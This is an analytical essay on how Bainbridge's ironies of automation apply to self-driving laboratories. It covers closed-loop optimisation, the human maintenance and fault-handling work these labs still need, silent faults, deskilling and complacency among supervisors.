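# Ironies of automation in self-driving laboratories

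## What a self-driving laboratory does and what work it leaves to people

In a self-driving laboratory (SDL), robots carry out experiments and an algorithm uses the results to choose the next ones. Researchers have built SDLs mainly for chemistry, materials science and biology, typically to search a very large number of possible recipes for the one that gives the best yield or the most stable material. Earlier laboratory machines included automatic titrators and clinical analysers, which went on sale in the 1950s according to Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Rise of the Robochemist*, but a person decided what those machines should run. According to King (2026) in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, automation becomes an SDL only when the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results form a closed loop, in which the system repeatedly chooses, runs, measures and learns from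 experiments without a person deciding each step.

King traces the design to Eve, a drug-screening robot from his research programme that debuted in 2015. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes two earlier candidates: a 1982 chromatography system that adjusted its own solvent mixture until it separated compounds better, and a 1988 platform that used a robotic arm and a light sensor to tune a chemical reaction. Interest faded in the 1990s and returned in the 2010s with better robots and machine learning.

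People who work with an SDL do fewer experiments by hand. They supply, watch and repair the equipment that runs the experiments, so their position is roughly that of an operator in a chemical plant's control room. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process leaves its operators the hardest and rarest tasks while removing the practice those tasks require, which she called an irony of automation. Whether this applies to laboratories is partly an open question. Nobody appears to have measured whether scientists who supervise an SDL lose skill, so much of the evidence has to come from other occupations. The work left to the supervisor is easier to establish because the people who build these laboratories describe it. Here "supervisor" means the scientist or technician responsible for an SDL while it runs, whatever their job title.

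### The closed loop on one small platform

*A user's guide to your first self-driving liquid handling lab* (Maroulis, Waynor and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build a cheap SDL and reports a complete run on it. A pen plotter, a machine made for drawing, carries a needle over a plate of small wells. A syringe pump draws liquid up through the needle and pushes it out, and a plate reader measures how much light each well absorbs. The parts cost less than $1,000, not counting the pump and the reader, which most laboratories already own.

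The run involved a standard test for glucose oxidase, an enzyme that acts on glucose and produces hydrogen peroxide. A second enzyme, horseradish peroxidase, uses the peroxide to oxidise a compound called ABTS, which turns blue-green. The faster a well changes colour, the more active the glucose oxidase. The optimiser, the algorithm that selects the next experiment from the results so far, could vary the concentrations of glucose, ABTS and both enzymes. People set the permitted range for each (2.6 to 13 nanomolar for glucose oxidase, for instance). They also kept the peroxidase concentration high enough that it would not limit the rate of colour change, a constraint the optimiser could not have derived itself.

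The software began with 16 mixtures spread across the permitted ranges, as many as the tubing could prepare at once. The robot made them, adding glucose last because glucose starts the reaction. The reader then measured each well at a wavelength of 405 nanometres every 15 seconds for two and a half minutes, and the rate of change gave the enzyme's activity. The optimiser received a table of four concentrations and one activity for each mixture.

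It worked on that table in two steps. First it fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted activity for any untested mixture together with a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. Then it scored the untested mixtures by their expected improvement. If $f(x)$ is the unknown activity of mixture $x$ and $f^*$ is the best activity measured so far, the score is

$$EI(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ f(x) - f^*)\right]$$

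where the average runs over the values that the model considers possible. A mixture can score well because the model predicts high activity, or because the model is so unsure about it that high activity remains a live possibility. The optimiser chose six mixtures, the robot made them, the reader measured them, and the software refitted the model to the longer table. After four such rounds, or 40 mixtures in all, the run stopped.

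It raised measured activity, mostly in the first two rounds. The model's R², the share of the variation in activity that it could predict, fell from 0.65 to 0.33 after the first round and then climbed to 0.80. Maroulis and colleagues attribute the drop to the arrival of very active mixtures, which the model could not yet predict, and their plots of predicted against measured activity support this. But somebody had to look at the plots, because a partly clogged needle in that round might also have caused a drop.

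The design doesn't need anyone to choose mixtures once the run has begun, but people have a good deal of work to do beforehand. Someone has to fill the tubing with water, keep air bubbles out of it, dispense test volumes in triplicate, compare them with the volumes requested and enter a correction for the pump. Maroulis and colleagues report that it took substantial effort to find a protocol that gave reproducible readings. After the run, they compared what the model had learned with known chemistry and found that the two agreed. In both, more enzyme and more glucose sped up the reaction, while the peroxidase had little effect. They could make this good check because the chemistry of glucose oxidase is so familiar. A laboratory searching for a new material will often have much less to compare its model with.

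### Five levels of autonomy

Researchers commonly grade SDLs on a five-level scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. The table combines Tobias and Wahab's version with the one in *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* (2025), which is more explicit about people's share of the work at the lower levels.

| Level | What the system does | What people still do |
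|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted operation | Single tasks, such as dispensing liquids or analysing data | Most of the work |
| 2. Partial autonomy | Several steps in sequence, or one intellectual step such as drafting a protocol | Set up the equipment and supervise it |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Repeated cycles of choosing, running and interpreting experiments | Supply the hypothesis or goal, and step in when something abnormal happens |
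| 4. High autonomy | The same, plus writing protocols and revising hypotheses between cycles | Supply the first hypotheses, goals and plans |
| 5. Full autonomy | The whole scientific method | Set broad goals, restock, maintain the equipment and receive the results |

Tobias and Wahab put most existing self-driving laboratories at level 3 and a few at level 4. Nobody had built a level 5 system when they wrote.

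The right-hand column still has entries at level 5, which is still theoretical. People refill bottles, service machines and decide what the laboratory is for. The laboratory takes over planning experiments, running them and interpreting the results, which is most of what a scientist trains to do.

The scale is also a poor guide to how often a supervisor has to step in. The field's best-known machine is a mobile robotic chemist that Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described in 2020. It moved around a laboratory and operated the instruments much as a person would. In eight days it carried out 688 experiments and found better catalysts for producing hydrogen from water. Tobias and Wahab place it at level 3, while *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* places it at level 4. The two grades seem to measure different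 things, and neither is based on a count of human interventions. Tobias and Wahab require a level 4 system to revise hypotheses, whereas the Liverpool robot searched by statistics alone, with no model of chemical theory. The other scale reserves level 4 for systems that automate a whole workflow, including its setup and the response to unusual conditions.

A second scheme, which Tobias and Wahab also describe, scores hardware and software separately. The enzyme platform would reach level 2 of 3 for software, since people set the ranges and the computer picks experiments within them over several cycles. The top hardware grade is a fully automated laboratory "with only manual restocking, resetting and maintenance". Tobias and Wahab consider software the more important dimension, because the intellectual content of experiments is what moves a science forward. That is reasonable for judging how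 much an SDL can discover, but the hardware score is probably a better guide to what its supervisor will have to do, including overnight.

### The work around the loop

Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation*, call all this remaining work "care", which they define as the tasks, managed by humans, that maintain and support an automated system. Some of these tasks are part of planning. A scientist's protocol is usually abstract, so somebody has to translate it into instructions that particular machines can execute, then book the machines and the reagents. In their example, a protocol calls for 200 microlitres of a sample but the equipment can only handle 100, so a person rewrites the step as two portions. The other tasks take place during operation, when people prepare the experiment, restock supplies, monitor the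 system, deal with errors and clean up.

Ochiai and colleagues give three reasons why the machines cannot do this work themselves. Most automated systems cannot recognise their surroundings and so cannot adapt to them. They also operate within fixed constraints and depend on users to specify the starting conditions. Finally, a working laboratory keeps changing as other experiments use up reagents or occupy instruments, so someone has to check and arrange things just before a run. A robot programmed to pick up a tube of ethanol from a certain rack will reach for that rack even if a colleague has moved the tube.

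This dependence also limits what an SDL can study. People must refine the robot's protocol by trial and error for each new kind of experiment, which favours campaigns that repeat one procedure many times. It also limits how many experiments can run at once, since any of them may need a person to deal with an error.

Ochiai and colleagues argue for a new kind of laboratory that would look after itself, so they have some reason to emphasize the burden of care, and they do not measure it in hours or interventions. But their description fits what others report. On the enzyme platform, people had to do the priming and calibration and work out the protocol. Zhu and colleagues, writing about chemistry robots generally, also find that automated systems depend on human setup, supervision and frequent intervention.

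In November 2026 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published AutoDNA, a far more capable system in which several AI agents search the literature, select reagents, write the code that drives the instruments and adjust the next steps based on the results. Nakamura (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* ("How far can AI work in the laboratory?"), reports that it coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through 11,382 device operations, storing data in DNA and reading it back without error. AutoDNA had taken over much of the planning half of care, including translating protocols into machine instructions, which Ochiai and colleagues had assigned to people a year earlier. People still did much of the physical half, such as refilling reagents and consumables and maintaining the equipment.

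So the inventory, as of late 2026, looks something like this:

- Setting the goal, the variables and their permitted ranges, and deciding when to stop.
- Turning a protocol into something the equipment can execute. AI systems now do part of this.
- Loading samples, reagents and consumables, and removing waste.
- Calibrating instruments and checking that the calibration still holds.
- Cleaning and routine maintenance.
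- Clearing faults, which may mean diagnosing them first.
- Judging whether the results are believable and what they mean.

These tasks differ greatly in how much skill they take and how predictable they are. Refilling a bottle takes minutes and little training, and it happens on a schedule. Diagnosing a fault may take a detailed understanding of both the chemistry and the machine, and nobody can predict when it will be necessary. A takeover occurs when a supervisor steps in to diagnose, stop, repair or continue what the automation was doing. Most of the tasks above are not takeovers.

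### How much attention a run needs

Published accounts mostly omit how many hours of human work a typical campaign takes. The Liverpool robot's 688 experiments in eight days and AutoDNA's 11,382 operations are measures of output, not of how often a person had to attend to the machine. Zhu and colleagues say that systems such as the Liverpool robot and a successor that linked mobile robots to more instruments greatly reduced the need for people, but often still required manual preparation or manual steps between stations.

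Some campaigns needed much more human work. One of Tobias and Wahab's notable examples is a 2022 system that optimised a widely used reaction for joining carbon atoms. An algorithm chose the conditions, but people dispensed the liquid reagents, loaded the vials into the machine and analysed the products by hand. Staffing gives another rough indication of how much work is left to people. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a $1 million automated setup at the Innovative Genomics Institute in California that isolates microbes from the guts of cattle. It runs with one automation engineer and one microbiologist, which is a small staff for a project of that size, but it still needs both specialists.

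Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, proposed measures to make SDLs easier to compare. They argued that the speed of optimisation in one study is a poor guide to how a platform would do in another. One of their measures is operational lifetime. The unassisted lifetime is how long a platform can run with no human intervention, and the assisted lifetime is how long it can run when people do intervene, for instance to replace reagents or clean a part. If a stock solution spoils after one day while the pumps and tubing last a month, the unassisted lifetime is a day and the assisted lifetime is a month. A paper that reports only "a month of continuous operation" would leave out about thirty visits to replace the solution. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) also derived three metrics, using a robot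 that mixes colours, so that facilities could tell prospective users accurately what their equipment can do.

Even a conscientious report may undercount the human work and so make an SDL look more independent than it was. Zhu and colleagues note that automated records tend to omit what people do around the automation, such as making a small adjustment, deciding something during setup, or noticing something in passing. They worry about reproducibility, since another laboratory cannot copy a step that nobody wrote down.

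Experts who build SDLs say that none can yet operate without human intervention, according to DSS's *Self-driving labs are changing how chemists work* (2026), a digest that Thailand's Department of Science Service published in June. This testimony is the best evidence on the question, but it is not a survey, and one counterexample would refute it. AutoDNA, published more than four months after the digest, is not a counterexample. The testimony is fairly credible because many of these experts work at start-ups that have strong commercial reasons to claim the opposite.

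### Faults that stop a run and faults that do not

A stopping fault halts the run or raises an alarm. Zhu and colleagues list the usual causes, such as a spilled liquid, a misplaced vial or irregularly shaped glassware, any of which can stop an entire workflow. Scientific American reports that at the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, the robots stop and a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message when a rack jams or an ingredient runs out. Stopping faults waste time and sometimes samples, but nobody has to watch for them because the interruption alerts staff.

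A silent fault lets the run continue and yields data that look valid. Suppose, for example, that a bubble in the enzyme platform's tubing makes every small dose come out short. Maroulis and colleagues do not report this fault, but the platform's pump is least accurate at small volumes. With such a bubble, wells that should hold a little enzyme would hold less than the table records. No alarm would sound, and the plate reader would still return an ordinary-looking number for each well.

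The problem might not show up in the statistics either. The Gaussian process on that platform includes a term for random noise, which can absorb errors that scatter in both directions, but the model would fit a consistent shortfall as though it were a property of the enzyme. The R² score comes from cross-validation, in which the software predicts a hidden part of the data from the rest and compares the prediction with the hidden values. Both parts contain the same error, so the model could score well while being wrong about the chemistry.

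In a closed loop, a silent fault also affects which experiments are chosen next. If a faulty reading is too low, the optimiser tends to avoid that region of recipes and may leave a good one untested. If it is too high, the optimiser tends to send more experiments to the same region. The high reading also raises $f^*$, the best activity so far, which every other mixture has to beat. A scientist working by hand can make the same mistake, but would handle the wells between experiments and might see the bubble.

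A person at the bench can easily see a liquid starting to boil, a gas condensing or crystals forming in a solution. Zhu and colleagues report that such changes are difficult for robots to detect or interpret. If crystals form where the protocol assumes a clear solution, a robot that cannot detect them will carry on and measure whatever is left in the liquid.

Whether a mishap causes a stopping fault or a silent one depends as much on the sensors as on the mishap itself. A dropped vial causes a stopping fault if the gripper can detect that it is empty. Otherwise, the robot may continue without the vial, and the optimiser may receive a reading near zero and record it as the result of a bad recipe. Adding a sensor can therefore turn a silent fault into a stopping fault, which gives the supervisor more alarms and better data. A laboratory with few alarms may be very reliable or may just have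 few sensors, and the supervisor can't tell which from the alarm log alone.

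## Bainbridge's argument and its application to laboratories

Telling a reliable SDL from one that merely has too few sensors takes expertise, and Bainbridge's argument is about how automation affects such expertise. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Bainbridge argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be, although people might expect operators to matter less as engineers automate more of a plant.

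Bainbridge's five-page paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. She was thinking mainly of the process industries, such as chemicals and power generation, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers in a process plant might automate normal running and shutdown but leave operators to start the process and deal with anything abnormal.

### What the designer leaves behind

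Bainbridge starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and therefore try to remove them. She thought designers' own mistakes could be a major source of operating problems, though people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish. Operators also keep the tasks that designers don't know how to automate, which may form an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought much about supporting. The SDL supervisor's tasks, which range from refilling bottles to judging whether a result is believable, look much like such a collection.

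In an automated plant, the operator has to monitor the system and, if something goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge illustrates the skill needed to take over with the example of moving a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators do this smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced ones overshoot in both directions. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may now be an inexperienced one. When a takeover is needed, something is probably already wrong with the process, and it may need unusual actions, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

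Diagnosis depends on knowledge more than on hands, and Bainbridge thought that automation threatened this as well. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. They also develop a working knowledge of a process by trying things and finding out whether they worked, so operators who learn the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it. (She also doubted that anyone can watch for rare events for long, or take over quickly without knowing the current state of the process, but those difficulties would remain even if operators never lost any skill.)

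This led her to worry about later generations of operators. The automated systems of 1983 were monitored by former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", but later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Most people who supervise an SDL today presumably learned their chemistry at the bench. If so, the fact that they cope is only weak evidence against Bainbridge, because her argument implies that problems will arise when their successors take over.

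Bainbridge allowed an exception for plants with frequent alarms, where operators get plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it as part of their normal work. "Perhaps the final irony", she wrote, is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed case studies from three domains that depend heavily on technology. They concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that Bainbridge's ironies remained. They could not say how common the problems were because they relied on published or reported cases, and failures are more likely to be written up than long periods of uneventful operation.

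### The argument in five steps

Bainbridge did not number her argument, but it can be restated like this:

1. Automation is imperfect, so exceptions occur.
2. A person remains responsible for dealing with the exceptions.
3. Exceptions take more skill than routine work.
4. People acquire that skill, and keep it, by doing routine work.
5. Automation removes the routine work.

If all five steps hold, the person responsible for the hardest cases becomes less and less able to handle them. Steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 are factual claims that someone could in principle check in a particular laboratory. Step 2 is a decision about how to organise the work. All five can hold for some of a supervisor's tasks but not for others.

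The evidence for step 1 is good. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) concludes that SDLs fail more often because the decision loop becomes unreliable under physical conditions, such as clogged dispensers or mixtures that gel too early, than because the optimiser is slightly suboptimal. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes "dark laboratories", which aim to keep running and handle their own faults, but judges robust recovery to be still immature. These are expert judgements rather than counts of failures. If step 1 were false, there would be no exceptions and the rest of the argument would not apply.

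Step 2 is easier to avoid in a laboratory than in an aircraft. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and inexpensive. A pilot can't do that in the air, but many SDLs can stop in the middle of a run and lose only a plate of samples, so nobody has to rescue the process under pressure. This works only for stopping faults, though. A silent fault that corrupts the data doesn't trigger a shutdown, and whoever publishes the results is still responsible for them.

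The evidence on step 3 is mixed. Many exceptions need only a fresh bottle of reagent. On the SDL that *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes, the software deals with the device errors it recognises, so any fault it passes on is by definition unexpected. Most of these faults are temporary, such as a sensor that timed out, and clear when the software rebuilds its connection to the platform. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the system calls a person. By then the software has tried the easy remedies, so the faults that reach a person should be harder on average than those it handles itself. Better automation would therefore tend to make step 3 truer. If step 3 were false, a technician with a checklist could deal with whatever came up, and lost practice would matter much less.

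Whether the argument applies to laboratories seems to depend mainly on step 4. King notes that building and maintaining an integrated laboratory takes expertise in robotics, control and software as well as in analytical science and the field under study. Pipetting by hand doesn't teach people to debug a robot's control software, whereas working with an SDL gives them more practice at it, so for that skill the argument fails or is even reversed. The argument applies much better to chemical judgement, such as recognising that a yield is implausible or that a solution looks wrong.

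Even chemical judgement may not depend on routine work. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) point out that simulation with deliberate practice has outperformed traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. They add that someone would have to assess, task by task, whether designed exercises reproduce the range of cases people meet in ordinary work. If the exercises do, step 4 fails, and a laboratory could automate the routine work and train people separately.

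Step 5 is the easiest to check, because a laboratory could record who does what. In many places it holds only partly. In the 2022 system for joining carbon atoms, for example, people kept much of the bench work. King writes that most laboratory automation remains fixed and highly structured, which suggests that people still do much of the less standard bench work. Where step 5 fails, people stay in practice, but the laboratory saves little of their time.

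### Overseeing a system that learns

Unlike the controllers in Bainbridge's plants, the optimiser in an SDL changes its behaviour as results come in. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that all of Bainbridge's ironies apply to AI and that AI adds five more.

One irony is that the more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the less able people are to understand it. People rely on a mental model, a working idea of how a system behaves, to decide where to look and what to expect. A system that has learned from data usually has no explicit rules to inspect, so people have to build their mental model from experience, and Endsley reports that they often get it wrong. If the system keeps learning, even a correct mental model goes out of date.

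How much this matters depends on the SDL. On the enzyme platform, a supervisor's idea of where the optimiser will search next may be wrong one round later. But that platform has only four variables, and a supervisor can plot what the model has learned about each of them. A system like AutoDNA, whose AI agents write their own instrument code, would be much harder to anticipate.

Endsley also argues that the more capable the AI, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings. People who suspect they have lost track of a situation normally slow down and gather information, but they may not notice that they have lost track. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found a very poor correlation between people's measured situation awareness (knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will probably do next) and their own ratings of it. In a survey of Tesla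 drivers, 46% believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent. Nobody seems to have asked SDL supervisors the same questions.

Her other three ironies are that AI is still not that intelligent, that its biases are hard to see, and that fluent language makes it harder to judge how far to trust an answer. The claim about intelligence relies on the ChatGPT of early 2023 and is the most dated. The rest would get worse as AI improves. The point about language applies where AI agents report to the supervisor in prose, because a confident summary can leave out the cues people use to judge data, such as their source and how noisy they are.

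Most of this concerns understanding rather than skill. A superb chemist who works at the bench every day could still fail to see why an optimiser had abandoned a promising region, and more bench practice wouldn't help. Endsley wrote that researchers had done relatively little work on how AI affects the way people develop and maintain skills.

### Who has applied the argument to laboratories

In *Automating the practice of science* (2025), Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, including King, cite Bainbridge in discussing what they call the "paradox of automation". The paradox is that the more efficient an automated system is, the more vital human oversight becomes. Their main reason is that an automated system may keep building on a mistake until somebody corrects the system or switches it off. They expect people to contribute less often to complex and uncertain tasks but to matter more when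 they do.

That covers roughly the first three steps. Musslick and colleagues do not argue that supervisors will lose the ability to contribute. They come closest when they remark that writing literature reviews helps scientists develop their conceptual frameworks, and that overusing language models for reviews puts this at risk. Their discussion of training is mostly about new skills that scientists will need, such as evaluating the output of automated systems. Their paradox is therefore about how much people matter, and it would hold even if nobody lost any skill. The article is a perspective with no data of its own.

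da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, go further. Writing in the journal *Digital Discovery* in June, they define deskilling in SDLs as "the gradual erosion of hands-on experimental expertise", especially among people at the beginning of their careers, as automated systems take over the physical and cognitive work. Their examples include the feel of a pipette when something is off, familiarity with the quirks of equipment, and a sense of when to question an automated result.

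Their definition combines two processes that need different evidence. One is skill decay, in which a person loses a skill through disuse. The other is failure to acquire the skill at all, because the person trained after the task was automated. da Silva and colleagues think that experienced scientists can draw on their years of manual work for a while but will eventually start to lose their skills, and that young scientists may never develop them. This is Bainbridge's worry about generations, applied to laboratories.

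The article is an opinion piece and presents no new data on skill. It cites the adage "use it or lose it" to support the idea that experienced researchers' skills decay. It also tabulates several surveys, including one by the publisher Elsevier in which 58% of 3,000 researchers used AI in their work and only 27% felt adequately trained. These surveys covered researchers' use and opinions of AI in general but did not test whether anyone had become worse at experiments, and most respondents probably never supervise an SDL.

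Its main illustration is the A-Lab in Berkeley, whose team claimed in 2023 to have made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new and that many of the claims came from errors of analysis. *Nature* later published a correction. The episode is decent support for the claim that checking an SDL's output takes expertise, but it is poor evidence of deskilling, because nothing in the account indicates that the A-Lab's scientists had lost the relevant skill or that automation had kept them from learning it. They may instead have trusted the automated analysis too much, or published too quickly.

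da Silva and colleagues contrast the A-Lab with a success story, in which human experts checked what an autonomous laboratory proposed. The reference they give for it has the same title and lead author as the original A-Lab paper. Either they cited the wrong work or they have used one laboratory as both the warning and the example to follow. This doesn't refute their account of deskilling, which is plausible, but the article can't carry much weight as evidence for it.

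Others have made similar claims more briefly. *auto-psych* (2026), which presents a system that automates psychology experiments, warns that automating science removes opportunities for training and might leave fewer people qualified to judge what the systems produce. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same point about people who use AI agents and never develop the foundational skills for the task. The argument has been applied to laboratories several times, but the effect hasn't been measured there. The repetition adds little evidence, since these authors rely on Bainbridge and on studies of other occupations.

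### How close to flawless?

Musslick and colleagues write that if automation were flawless, human oversight would be unnecessary and the paradox would not exist. This amounts to denying step 1. Nobody expects flawless automation soon, so it is more useful to ask how close to flawless a laboratory's automation would have to be for the paradox to disappear.

Long runs set a demanding standard. If each operation has a small probability $p$ of failing, independently of the others, the chance that a run of $n$ operations contains no failure is

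$$P(\text{no failure}) = (1-p)^n$$

With one failure per 10,000 operations, a run as long as AutoDNA's 11,382 would have only about a 32% chance of being free of failures. For a 99% chance, the equipment could fail about once in 1.1 million operations. (These are illustrative failure rates, not AutoDNA's own.)

More than the equipment would have to be flawless. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a system for checking protocols and monitoring liquid-handling robots, distinguishes two ways a run can go wrong without any warning. The robot may fail physically without the log recording it, or it may correctly execute a protocol that is valid as code but wrong for the assay. *AEGIS* cites the A-Lab's 41 successes in 58 attempts to illustrate that a completed run isn't necessarily a successful experiment. The dispute over those 41 shows that the results also have to be interpreted correctly.

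In another respect, a laboratory needs less than flawless automation. Gan and Gan, who model organisations that use both people and an automated checker to find errors, list situations in which the reserve of human skill can be small or even zero. A second independent check may still be working, or the organisation may be able to delay the decision, suspend the work or get outside experts in time. Laboratories can often do these things. The number of failures matters less than how many go unnoticed and how much harm they do. An SDL that jams every day could escape Bainbridge's argument if it always detects the jam and loses only cheap samples, but one that makes a single undetected error a year might not if that error ends up in a paper or a drug programme.

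Better automation can also leave people less able to take over when it fails. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, people using the least informative of three checkers found 86.8% of errors while the checker worked, compared with 99.3% for people using the most informative one. But with the most informative checker, the organisation found it worthwhile to stop routine practice altogether. When that checker first failed, its people found only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the least informative checker. These figures come from a model with chosen parameters. Averaged over a long history that included the failures, the organisation with the most informative checker still missed fewer errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the least informative. Bainbridge could therefore be right about the operators and it could still be sensible to automate, provided the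 laboratory can tolerate a period of missed errors when the checker fails.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for why practice runs out. Suppose that an AI system fails with probability $\pi$, that people work a share $h$ of the cases themselves, that they learn from failures at rate $\varphi$, and that their skill erodes at rate $\gamma$ on the cases they leave to the machine. Skill holds steady or grows if $\varphi \pi h \geq \gamma(1-h)$, so the smallest share of cases that people must work is

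$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi \pi + \gamma}$$

If skills are learned and eroded at the same rate, people would have to handle 91% of cases themselves when the system fails one time in ten, and 99% when it fails one time in a hundred. There would then be hardly any reason to have the system. The formula harshly assumes that people learn only when the machine fails. A chemist who runs a successful reaction by hand presumably learns something too, and this would lower the share. But the share would still rise with reliability unless people learned exactly as much from checking a correct output as from diagnosing a failure.

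Other models give very different amounts. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) predicts that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most of people's capability. Preserving most capability is a looser goal than keeping skill constant, which partly explains the difference. Nobody has fitted either model to a laboratory, so a laboratory manager cannot use them to decide how much bench work to keep.

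Someone would also have to pay for this practice. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a firm deciding how much to involve its workers in a task that AI usually does better. They find that involvement can be highest when the AI is moderately reliable, because a system that often fails is barely worth using and one that never fails gives workers nothing to stay ready for. If laboratories behave like this firm, they will cut back on practice as their equipment improves, well before it is flawless. The worst position is probably an intermediate one, where faults are too rare to keep anyone in practice but still too serious to ignore.

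A laboratory would need evidence that it had passed that point. By a standard statistical rule, it takes about 3,000 experiments without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. At its 2020 pace, the Liverpool robot could run that many in about five weeks, but each experiment would also need an independent check for silent faults. Skilled chemists would have to do the checking where a second instrument can't, so the laboratory would still need them to test whether it could work without them.

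## Noticing that an experiment has gone wrong

Before a supervisor can step in, somebody has to notice the fault. If the fault is silent, they usually have to see that the data look odd, or suspect data that look ordinary. Bainbridge gave three reasons why people do this kind of monitoring badly, and some apply to laboratories better than others.

### Attention, checking and compensation

Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that an alarm system has to monitor the process instead, which leaves open who will notice when the alarm system fails. A classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them log readings, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what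 they are.

A run in a self-driving laboratory can last for days, so supervisors rarely watch it continuously and mostly review the results afterwards. This has an advantage over monitoring a control-room display, because they can go back to a suspicious number. The half-hour limit on sustained attention comes from people watching displays, so it is a poor guide to how well someone reads a spreadsheet of 300 yields.

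Bainbridge also wrote, and this probably matters more here, that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at to control the process, but may miss changes in the others. A chemist at the bench notices bubbles and crystals in the same way, without setting out to monitor anything.

Checking an automatic controller's decisions is also hard because the company installed it to do the job better than the operator who now has to check it. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". If engineers can specify the decisions fully, a computer makes them faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and that judgement may not be reliable if the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough.

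The supervisor of a self-driving laboratory (SDL) needs to check its measurements more than its optimiser's choices. Nobody can verify by eye that a Gaussian process with ten variables has picked the mixture with the highest expected improvement, but a poor choice wastes only one experiment and still adds a true measurement to the record. A false measurement does more harm because the optimiser bases later choices on it. People can often check measurements if they have time, and they usually have more time in a laboratory than in a control room. The Liverpool robot averaged 86 experiments a day, which is fast for a chemist but very slow for a control system. However, checking takes experts' time, and saving that time is much of the reason for building an SDL.

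Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe is slowly blocking, for instance, a controller can keep opening a valve to hold the flow at its target. The flow display stays normal until the valve can't open any further, and by then it may be too late for the operator to act. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Human performance tends to decline gradually under strain, and engineers counted this as an advantage of people over machines, but she thought they shouldn't copy it in computers.

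An optimiser can compensate in this way even if nobody designed it to. Suppose an enzyme works best at 8 nanomolar and a worn pump delivers only 80% of the requested amount. The optimiser will find that requests for 10 nanomolar give the best results, since the wells then contain 8. Activity is as high as with a good pump, but the laboratory reports an optimum of 10 nanomolar, and another laboratory with an accurate pump gets a worse result from the same recipe.

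If the pump keeps deteriorating, the optimiser will tend to request more and more enzyme. With an upper limit of 13 nanomolar, like the one on the enzyme platform, it could keep compensating until the pump delivered less than about 62% of each request. A supervisor would see nothing wrong in a plot of the best activity so far, but might see the requested concentrations creeping upward if those were plotted too.

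### Complacency

Bainbridge remarked in passing that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Psychologists later studied this as automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several flight-simulation tasks at once, with automation handling the engine monitoring. People missed many more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Those whose only task was monitoring the engines caught failures well.

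Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

SDL supervisors seem to be in this position. The machine works properly most of the time, and because it frees them for other work, other tasks nearly always compete for their attention. If the 2010 conclusions apply here, experienced chemists may also accept a bad result, and keeping supervisors skilled would not be enough to prevent this. But those conclusions come largely from simulated cockpits and similar tasks, so applying them to a scientist reading a day's results is an inference.

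A complacent chemist could find a fault if she looked for it, while one who has lost the skill to recognize it could look and still miss it. Both would let the same bad result through, so a laboratory can't tell from the error alone whether the cause was complacency or lost skill.

### Failed experiments and negative results

A plant operator usually knows what the readings should be. Bainbridge suggested showing target values on the display, though she admitted this is harder in batch processes, where the right values change over time. A research laboratory has no target values for its results, because it runs experiments to find out what the results will be. If a new catalyst gives no product, the catalyst may be useless or the robot may have failed to add it. If it gives twice as much product as expected, the laboratory may have made a discovery or the sample may be contaminated.

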